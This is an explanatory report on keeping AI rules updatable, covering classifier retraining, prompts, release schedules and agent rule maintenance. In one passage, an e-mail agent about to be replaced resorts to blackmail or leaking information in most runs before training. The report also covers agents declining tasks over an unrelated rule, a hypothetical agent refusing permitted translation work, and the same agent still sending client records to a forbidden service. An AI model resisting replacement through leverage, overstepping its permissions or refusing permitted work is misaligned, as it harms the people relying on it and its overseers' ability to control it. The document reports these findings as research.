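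A developer can also supply rules when the model runs, which lets each customer use different ones. But the model has to process these rules every time, and they have no effect if someone leaves them out, whereas rules trained into the weights are always present.

In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of the two. They extracted safety rules from 17 AI laws, draft laws and guidelines, and used the rules to train BabelGuard-7B, a classifier that detects unsafe text. An operator can give it one or more rules with each text, and it judges whether the text breaks them.

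To simulate a policy update, the researchers left a random 10% of the rules out of the first stage of training. They added these in a second stage, along with about five examples for each earlier rule to keep the classifier from forgetting it. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. After the update, the classifier scored 0.97 on simple requests and 0.90 on disguised ones, for both older and new rules. On AI-written responses, it scored 0.66 for older rules and 0.67 for new ones.

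This result is encouraging for developers who add rules, but it is weak evidence that the classifier forgot nothing. Zhao and colleagues did not report its scores on the older rules before the update, so a small decline could have gone unnoticed. They also supplied the relevant rule with every text, so the classifier did not have to remember it.

Other results from the same study help separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the three kinds of text.

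| | Rule not supplied | Rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the rule | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| After training on the rule | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The comparison is approximate because the first row covers only the 10% of rules the researchers held back, while the second covers all the rules. Supplying an unfamiliar rule seems to provide more than half the benefit of both training on the rule and supplying it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, another classifier that reads its policy at run time, averaged 0.77 on the same benchmark.

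The classifier scored 0.61 without the rule, using general judgement alone. General judgement helps when a new rule forbids something that already looks harmful, but it will favour the old answer when a revision permits something that used to count as a violation. Sadhu and colleagues found this weakness in the models they asked to judge compliance, which often gave the same verdict after the rule had been reversed.

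Reading rules at run time can also be slow. Gpt-oss-safeguard-20B took about 13 seconds per text and BabelGuard-7B about 1.5 seconds, while a smaller BabelGuard that reads no rules took about 0.06 seconds. Much of this difference comes from the models' sizes and the explanations BabelGuard-7B writes.

A prompt cannot update every rule. OpenAI intends its models to put Root rules above anything a customer writes. If OpenAI loosened a Root rule, a customer with an older model could not prompt it to follow the looser version, because a model that followed its training would refuse. Tightening a rule by prompt should be easier, since a customer can usually ask a model to do less than its developer allows.

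### Training a model on the opposite rule

There is little evidence on what happens when a developer trains a model on one rule and later on its opposite. The BabelSafe update only added rules, so its second-stage examples did not contradict the first-stage ones. *BMMS* used a single version of every document. *SIGMA* compared documents with different content, but its training started from the original model, not from one that had already learned another version. None of these studies can show how much of the old behaviour would remain.

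There is better evidence that training on rules can change behaviour outside the training examples. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues trained their model only on single exchanges about ethical dilemmas, then tested it as an e-mail agent that was about to be replaced. It resorted to acts such as blackmail or leaking information in 4% of runs, down from 79%. Its accuracy on difficult science questions also fell, from 85% to 82%, though this could be due to chance.

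The side effects can be unwelcome. When the researchers rewarded the model only for complying with the document, and not for meeting task-specific criteria, its score for carrying out harmful requests as an agent rose from 22.6 to 26.7 out of 100. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model after less than a week. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI's monitoring tools detected an increase in flagged content.

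Retraining a model on one revised rule could affect its compliance with rules that have not changed, so a developer has to check for this after every round of training. An employee, by contrast, is unlikely to become careless with passwords after learning a new rule about labelling images.

### One change and three models

Suppose three companies offer the same AI tutor to schools. The tutor's developer trained it to write an essay for any student who asks. On 1 March the developer changes the rule so that the tutor may only give feedback on the student's own draft.

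The first company waits 70 days for a retrained model. The second adds the new rule to its prompt on 1 March, and the third does nothing. This example assumes that the model follows a rule it was trained on in 90% of cases and gives feedback only in the other 10%, and that the prompt raises compliance with the new rule to 75%. These numbers are made up.

| How the model learns of the change | Compliance, first 70 days | Compliance after that | Average over 180 days |
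|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 10% | 90% | 59% |
| Prompt | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Not at all | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The retrained model eventually complies better, but its average compliance would take just over a year to overtake the prompted model's. If the developer revises the rule more often than that, the prompt gives higher compliance overall. Using the prompt for the first 70 days and the retrained model afterwards would give average compliance of 84%.

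Suppose the developer restores the old rule after 180 days. The third company's unchanged model immediately complies in 90% of cases. The second company gets the same result by deleting a line from its prompt. The first company's model is the only one that learned the new rule in training, so its compliance drops to 10% until another version arrives.

These averages leave out a weakness of the prompted model. In a long conversation, the added rule may lose its influence or drop out of the context, and the model would then probably go back to writing essays, while the retrained model would still give feedback.

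A company may not know which version of the rules its model learned. OpenAI offers developers a model called "chat-latest", and according to its *Changelog*, that name began to refer to a newer model on 24 November 2026. Asking the model about its rules is an unreliable way to find out. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to describe their safety rules and then tested their behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B's stated rules required it to refuse every request in 36 of 45 categories of harm, but across all 45 its behaviour matched its stated rules only about a quarter of the time. The tutoring companies would learn more by asking their models to write an essay than by asking them about their rules.

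## How can rules stay updatable without losing adherence?

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the classic argument for keeping rules reasonably constant. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he invented a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) summarizes the seventh as changing the rules so often "that the subject cannot orient his action by them".

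How many revisions this test allows depends on how quickly people can learn a new version and plan around it. Employees who need a month to learn a rule cannot plan their work around one that changes every week, but an AI agent that reads the current text before each task can. Frequent change also makes some of Rex's other failures more likely. He may not tell the people bound by the new rules about them, he may leave contradictory versions in force, or his officials may enforce something other than what he announced.

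INFLIBNET's *Lon L. Fuller*, an Indian university teaching text, quotes Fuller's line that "A law that changes every day is worse than no law". DORA's warning about constantly changing AI policies is almost identical. Fuller was arguing about what makes something a law, so he didn't measure compliance. His argument is a good reason to slow down revisions that people cannot absorb, but it doesn't show how many revisions are too many.

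### Advance notice with reasons

Announcing a change in advance and explaining it gives people time to learn the new version and less reason to resent it. Posey, Roberts and colleagues (2010), in *How Explanation Adequacy of Security Policy Changes Decreases Organizational Computer Abuse*, surveyed 397 full-time employees in banking, finance and insurance. They expected employees to judge an unwelcome security change by asking whether they would have been better off without it, whether the employer could have acted differently, and whether it should have. An employee who doesn't know how much weaker a three-character password is than a ten-character one will think the employer could have allowed the shorter one.

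Employees who heard about changes beforehand found the explanations more adequate than did those who heard only afterwards, apparently 41% of the sample. Adequate explanations and security training together accounted for nearly half of the variation in employees' trust in their employer, and trust accounted for almost a fifth of the variation in the computer abuse they admitted to.

In this model, notice affects abuse only through explanations and trust, so its own effect is probably much smaller than a fifth. The survey also cannot rule out that trusting employees judge explanations more kindly. Deliberate abuse also differs from ordinary non-compliance, because an employee who fully trusts the company can still forget the new rule. The later survey of 553 professionals on reactive computer abuse had similar findings, but some of the same researchers conducted it.

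The main drawback of giving notice before a rule changes is delay. Notice also gives people time to use a permission before it ends. If staff learn that they will lose access to a chatbot in four weeks, some may hurry to upload the files they still want it to process.

### Planned change

Frequent change may be easier to bear when people can see a plan behind it. In *Perceptions of organizational change*, Rafferty and Griffin (2006) asked employees how often their workplace changed, how deeply the changes affected it, and how well managers had planned them. They measured the employees' attitudes a month later and repeated the study the following year. Employees felt more uncertain when they saw change as very frequent and less uncertain when they saw it as well planned.

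An employer that has to revise its AI policy often could therefore reduce some of the uncertainty by publishing a revision schedule and saying which parts it expects to change. This addresses resentment and the suspicion that a rule won't last. But Rafferty and Griffin studied workplace changes in general, and they measured job satisfaction and intentions to leave, not compliance.

*The dimensions and effects of excessive change* (Johnson, 2016) measured active support for changes, which is closer to compliance. In healthcare management, more frequent, far-reaching and extensive change was associated with less of this support and with more emotional exhaustion and uncertainty. Informing people about changes may help. In *The impact of change process and context on change reactions and turnover* (2010), a study of a merger, employees who attended more information sessions became less anxious,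 and those who rated the information highly were more committed to the change.

However, people's reactions range from active resistance to enthusiasm, according to the Center for Creative Leadership's *Cumulative Cost of Change* (2015). Publishing a plan also has a downside if the organisation later departs from it, as the EU did when it postponed its deadline for high-risk AI systems.

### Fixed release dates

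Aviation has one of the strictest systems for changing information that many people rely on. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets common dates, 28 days apart, for important changes to routes, runways, radio frequencies and flight procedures. ICAO explains that pilots, air traffic controllers and flight-management computers must all work from the same information.

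ICAO's *Annex 15* (2018) requires each country's information service to send out certain changes to aeronautical information at least 42 days before they take effect, so that they reach users at least 28 days before. For major changes, such as a new runway for instrument flights at an international airport, it recommends 56 days. The changed information must then stay the same for at least 28 days after it takes effect, unless the change was temporary. If a country has no changes to announce, its service must send a notice saying that, so users don't have to wonder whether they missed one.

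Release dates for AI usage rules would mainly help people who miss announcements or do not know which version is current. If the four documents that a San José employee may have to follow all changed on the same day, the employee would have one date to remember instead of four. An employer can choose the dates for its own policy and any department rules, but not for a provider's terms or a law.

Annex 15 sets out the system but does not measure whether it improves compliance. Aviation also has advantages that offices lack, such as trained crews and computers that load the new data. The system delays changes, because one that misses a 42-day cut-off must wait for the next. Changes therefore take effect 42 to 70 days after the decision, or 56 on average. An employer whose rule changes took effect on quarterly dates, with 28 days' notice, would wait about 74 days on average, and up to 119.

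### Stable principles, a changing annex and review dates

Most of an AI policy does not need to change every quarter. An employer can put the lasting principles in a short main text and the details that go out of date, such as the list of approved tools, in an annex. When the annex changes, what people have learned about the principles and the habits they have built on them remain correct, so they have less to relearn. This helps when people fail to comply because they have not yet learned the new version or are still following an old habit.

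DORA recommends sorting AI uses into prohibited, permitted with guardrails, and allowed. These categories can stay the same while uses move between them, as coding with AI did in San José. DORA also suggests keeping the policy, the list of approved tools, and answers to common questions in one searchable place.

Each part of the policy can also have its own review date.

*Updating* (2024), advice for guideline developers from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), suggests reviewing principles every five to ten years, moderately active topics every three to five, and fast-moving ones at least yearly. Each recommendation should show when developers last reviewed the evidence and when they expect to do so again, so that readers can tell an old rule that is still correct from one that developers have neglected.

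NHMRC also separates updates from maintenance. Developers may correct wording at any time if they record it in a change log, but changing a recommendation requires new evidence, experts and consultation. An employer that did the same could announce only substantive changes and record typo corrections in the log, so staff would have less reason to ignore its notices.

This is advice, not a test of whether review dates improve compliance. Its drawbacks include more administration, since a policy with 40 rules, each reviewed every two years on average, needs 20 reviews a year. A principle and its annex can also come to contradict each other.

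### Removing rules

Removing rules reduces overload and frees time for learning the rules that remain. In June 2025, the Joint Commission (2025), which accredits American hospitals, announced that it was removing 714 requirements from its hospital programme, according to the American Hospital Association's *Joint Commission streamlines accreditation process, removes over 700 requirements* (2025). It had already cut 400 in 2023, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul*.

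The law firm Katten's *The Joint Commission's 2025 Accreditation Overhaul* (2025) reports that the Joint Commission cut its standards from 1,551 to 774. The commission checked every standard for redundancy, practicality, relevance and obsolescence. The new set took effect on 1 January 2026.

The revised Joint Commission standards may not give hospitals much less to do. ASHE's *Joint Commission Standards Receive Significant Updates*, written for hospital engineers, warns that the requirements were "consolidated, not eliminated". The number of detailed items in two chapters fell by 48% for hospitals, but broader items now cover the same requirements. AHE, an association for hospital cleaning managers, advised its members to spend six months comparing the old standards with the new.

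A large cut is therefore also a large revision that people have to learn. These reports describe the cuts but not their effect on compliance. An employer that wants to reduce overload should count the duties it removes, because merging two paragraphs doesn't reduce anyone's work if both duties remain.

### Building the rule into the tool

If people break a rule out of habit or fatigue, or because they never opened the notice, software can sometimes enforce it. For example, a company can block uploads of client files to outside chatbots and explain the new rule in the message that appears, so people learn about the change when they need to know it.

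Enforcing a rule through software can produce near-total compliance with the letter of the rule, as firewalls and password systems show. But people can still defeat its purpose, as they did by making trivial edits to passwords and sticking barcodes to doorjambs. Software also cannot enforce a rule that depends on judgement, such as one requiring people to check a chatbot's answer properly.

The same remedy works for AI agents. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents follow a user's earlier corrections, such as an instruction to delete temporary files before finishing. The test gave six models 19 tasks from one user's history, with 29 preferences to check.

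| What the agents received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved from a memory system | 42.5% |
| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit conditions and a check | 70.1% |

Choosing the relevant rules made almost no difference, but adding conditions and a check raised compliance by 16 percentage points. The experiment cannot show how much of that gain came from the check and how much from the clearer conditions. In a later test with simulated users, checking and correction reduced violations by 15 to 16 points on one set of tasks. The reduction was less than three points on another set, where agents already followed most of the rules.

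Many rules cannot be checked reliably. When Zhou and colleagues tried to build checks for 31 clear rules, their system correctly declined to build them for 19 because the available evidence could not show whether the agent had complied. Only eight of the other 12 rules got a check that passed every trial case.

### Replacing and re-testing agents' rules

An operator that revises a rule should overwrite the old version, since agents did worse on changed rules when old documents stayed in their files. TellOnce compares each new correction with the existing rules, then keeps, revises or replaces an existing rule or adds a new one. It also keeps the rules fixed while the agent is working on a request.

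In 16 test cases, the system chose the right kind of update 15 times, and in 13 of those it also picked the right rule to change. Zhou and colleagues did not test it over long periods in which a user's preferences kept changing. In their tests, the system found 93% of the rules relevant to a task when the collection held 47 rules but 80% when it held 497, so removing rules can help agents as well as people.

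It is hard to know which rules an agent no longer needs. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, an independent researcher, tracked the rules for his own coding agents over six weeks. They grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. After he cut them by about a third, they grew by 27% in three weeks.

He tested five old fixes. For each one, he made two copies of his files as they were just before the fix, added the fix to one copy, and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task three times in each.

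| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left counts in documents out of date | Code check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used a forbidden dash in a letter | Code check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiped unsaved notes | Blocked command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | Model declined the task | Model declined the task |

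Three of the failures did not recur even without their fixes, so newer models may no longer need some rules. But three runs are too few to show that a failure is gone, and the original failures happened on different models. The test of the forbidden dash left a written ban in place, so it doesn't show whether the agent still needs that ban.

An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did attempt the time estimates. It overestimated in two of three runs with the written rule and two of three without it. By contrast, a code check caught a forbidden dash that Claude Sonnet 5 had put in a letter, and the agent removed it.

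Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to retest the rule. His 30 runs took only ten minutes and cost about $3.55. The tests need some care, however. Sonnet 5.5 declined seven of the runs because another rule required it to put urgent deadlines first, and the old deadlines in the copied files looked imminent.

### Letting an AI system maintain the rules

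An AI system can also rewrite an agent's rules after each mistake. In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this with airline and shop agents whose written policies differed from what the graders required. For example, the airline's policy gave insured customers a refund if they cancelled for health or weather reasons, but the graders also required refunds for other unforeseen events. After each task, a tester said what the agent should have done, and a second model updated the agent's notes.

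These notes raised the success rate of an airline agent running on Gemini 3 Pro from 1% to 74% on tasks affected by such gaps. The rate was 90% when the researchers wrote the clarifications themselves. The difference was larger when the agent had to succeed four times in a row, which it did on 48% of tasks with its own notes and 87% with the researchers' clarifications. When the tester told the agent only whether it had passed or failed, its success rate was 31%, and it almost never succeeded four times in a row.

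When the insurance rule proved too narrow, the system made it so broad that the agent let a customer cancel for an ineligible reason. The system corrected the rule only after that mistake. Replaying old cases before releasing the revision could have caught the problem.

Choi and colleagues assumed that the tester was always right. They took their gaps from mismatches between a benchmark's policy documents and its answer key, and treated the answer key as correct. In a company, a mistaken tester could teach an agent to break a sound rule. Someone should therefore also correct the written policy, or staff and agents will follow different rules.

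### Urgent risks, loopholes and bad automatic rules

Some risks cannot wait for the next release date. If an AI tool starts leaking client data, a company cannot leave it in use for another 74 days. Aviation has a second channel for temporary and short-notice changes. Annex 15 lists 27 kinds of information that belong in that channel and 19 that must stay out, including general reminders of what is already published. A company could likewise block the leaking tool at once, explain why, and update the policy on the next release date, but this exception works only if few changes qualify for it. The company should not punish people for what they did before they could have known about the change, because that would be retroactive law, another of Rex's failures.

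Another worry about broad principles is that people can interpret them to suit themselves. This can happen without bad intentions, as it did with the freelancers who misjudged what counted as a "minor task". Putting specific examples in the annex helps, as does prohibiting unlisted tools until someone approves them. But detailed rules have loopholes too. The airline agent treated "health or weather" as a complete list, which the graders did not intend.

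The objection to automatic upkeep is the hardest to answer, because the experiments contain examples of bad rules. Even a fix that a person approves can cause new failures. The program Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added to keep his files up to date sometimes changed them while an agent was working. Human approval and replayed cases reduce the risk, but approval takes time, as the credit company found when its agent kept using an old policy. Approval can also become a formality. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites a report that users approve 93% of the permission requests they get from a coding agent. A sensible compromise is to let the system propose changes freely but require a person to approve any that loosen a rule.

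### One rule change from start to finish

Suppose a company has 500 staff, quarterly release dates and one AI support agent. Its policy lets staff put client data into any approved AI tool if they remove the names first. The data protection manager finds that colleagues can still identify clients from the remaining details, and decides to restrict client data to the company's own AI workspace. The support agent must also stop sending client records to an outside translation service. All the numbers in this example are made up.

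| Day | Staff | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The manager finds no sign of harm, so the change can wait for the release date on day 45 | A developer collects 40 past cases |
| 3 | The manager rewrites the annex, deletes the instructions on removing names and sets a review date | The developer overwrites the old rule in a test copy |
| 5 to 10 | Five colleagues try out the new wording | The developer replays the cases with both versions |
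| 12 | | The agent starts using the new rule |
| 17 | The manager sends a notice with the reason | |
| 45 | The rule takes effect and a filter blocks uploads to other tools | |
| 73 | The manager checks compliance | The developer checks a sample of conversations |

The notice goes to the 200 people who handle client data. If each spends ten minutes on it, that takes 33 working hours in total, compared with 83 if all 500 had to read it. The others can find the change in the log.

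The agent needs no notice, so it can switch as soon as it passes its tests. Switching early breaks no rule, because the old version allowed but did not require the agent to use the outside service. If the company were loosening the rule, the agent would have to wait until day 45.

In 20 of the 40 cases, the old and new rules require different actions, and in the other 20 they require the same one. The developer runs each case five times with each version, for 400 runs. At the price Hassanzadeh Aliabadi paid per run, this would cost about $47. With the new rule, the agent still sends client records to the translation service in 9 of 100 runs. In 6 of the other 100, it refuses to translate a public manual, which the rule still allows. The developer writes code to block the transfer of client records, adds a sentence about public documents to the rule, and runs the cases again.

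On day 73, the manager asks 60 of the 200 employees whether they may put a client's spreadsheet into an approved outside tool after removing the names. Forty-five correctly say no, 12 say yes, and three do not know. Yes was the right answer under the old rule, so about a fifth of all employees have probably missed the change, although with this sample the true share could be from 12% to 28%. Managers can tell those 12 about the change in person.

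The filter blocked 80 uploads in the first week and 20 in the fourth. If the people who tried those last 20 know the new rule, another announcement will not help. They may be acting out of habit, or the company's workspace may be unable to open their files, so the manager should ask them before tightening anything. Some of the decline could also come from staff switching to their own phones, which the filter does not cover. Asking staff anonymously which tools they use would help the manager find out.
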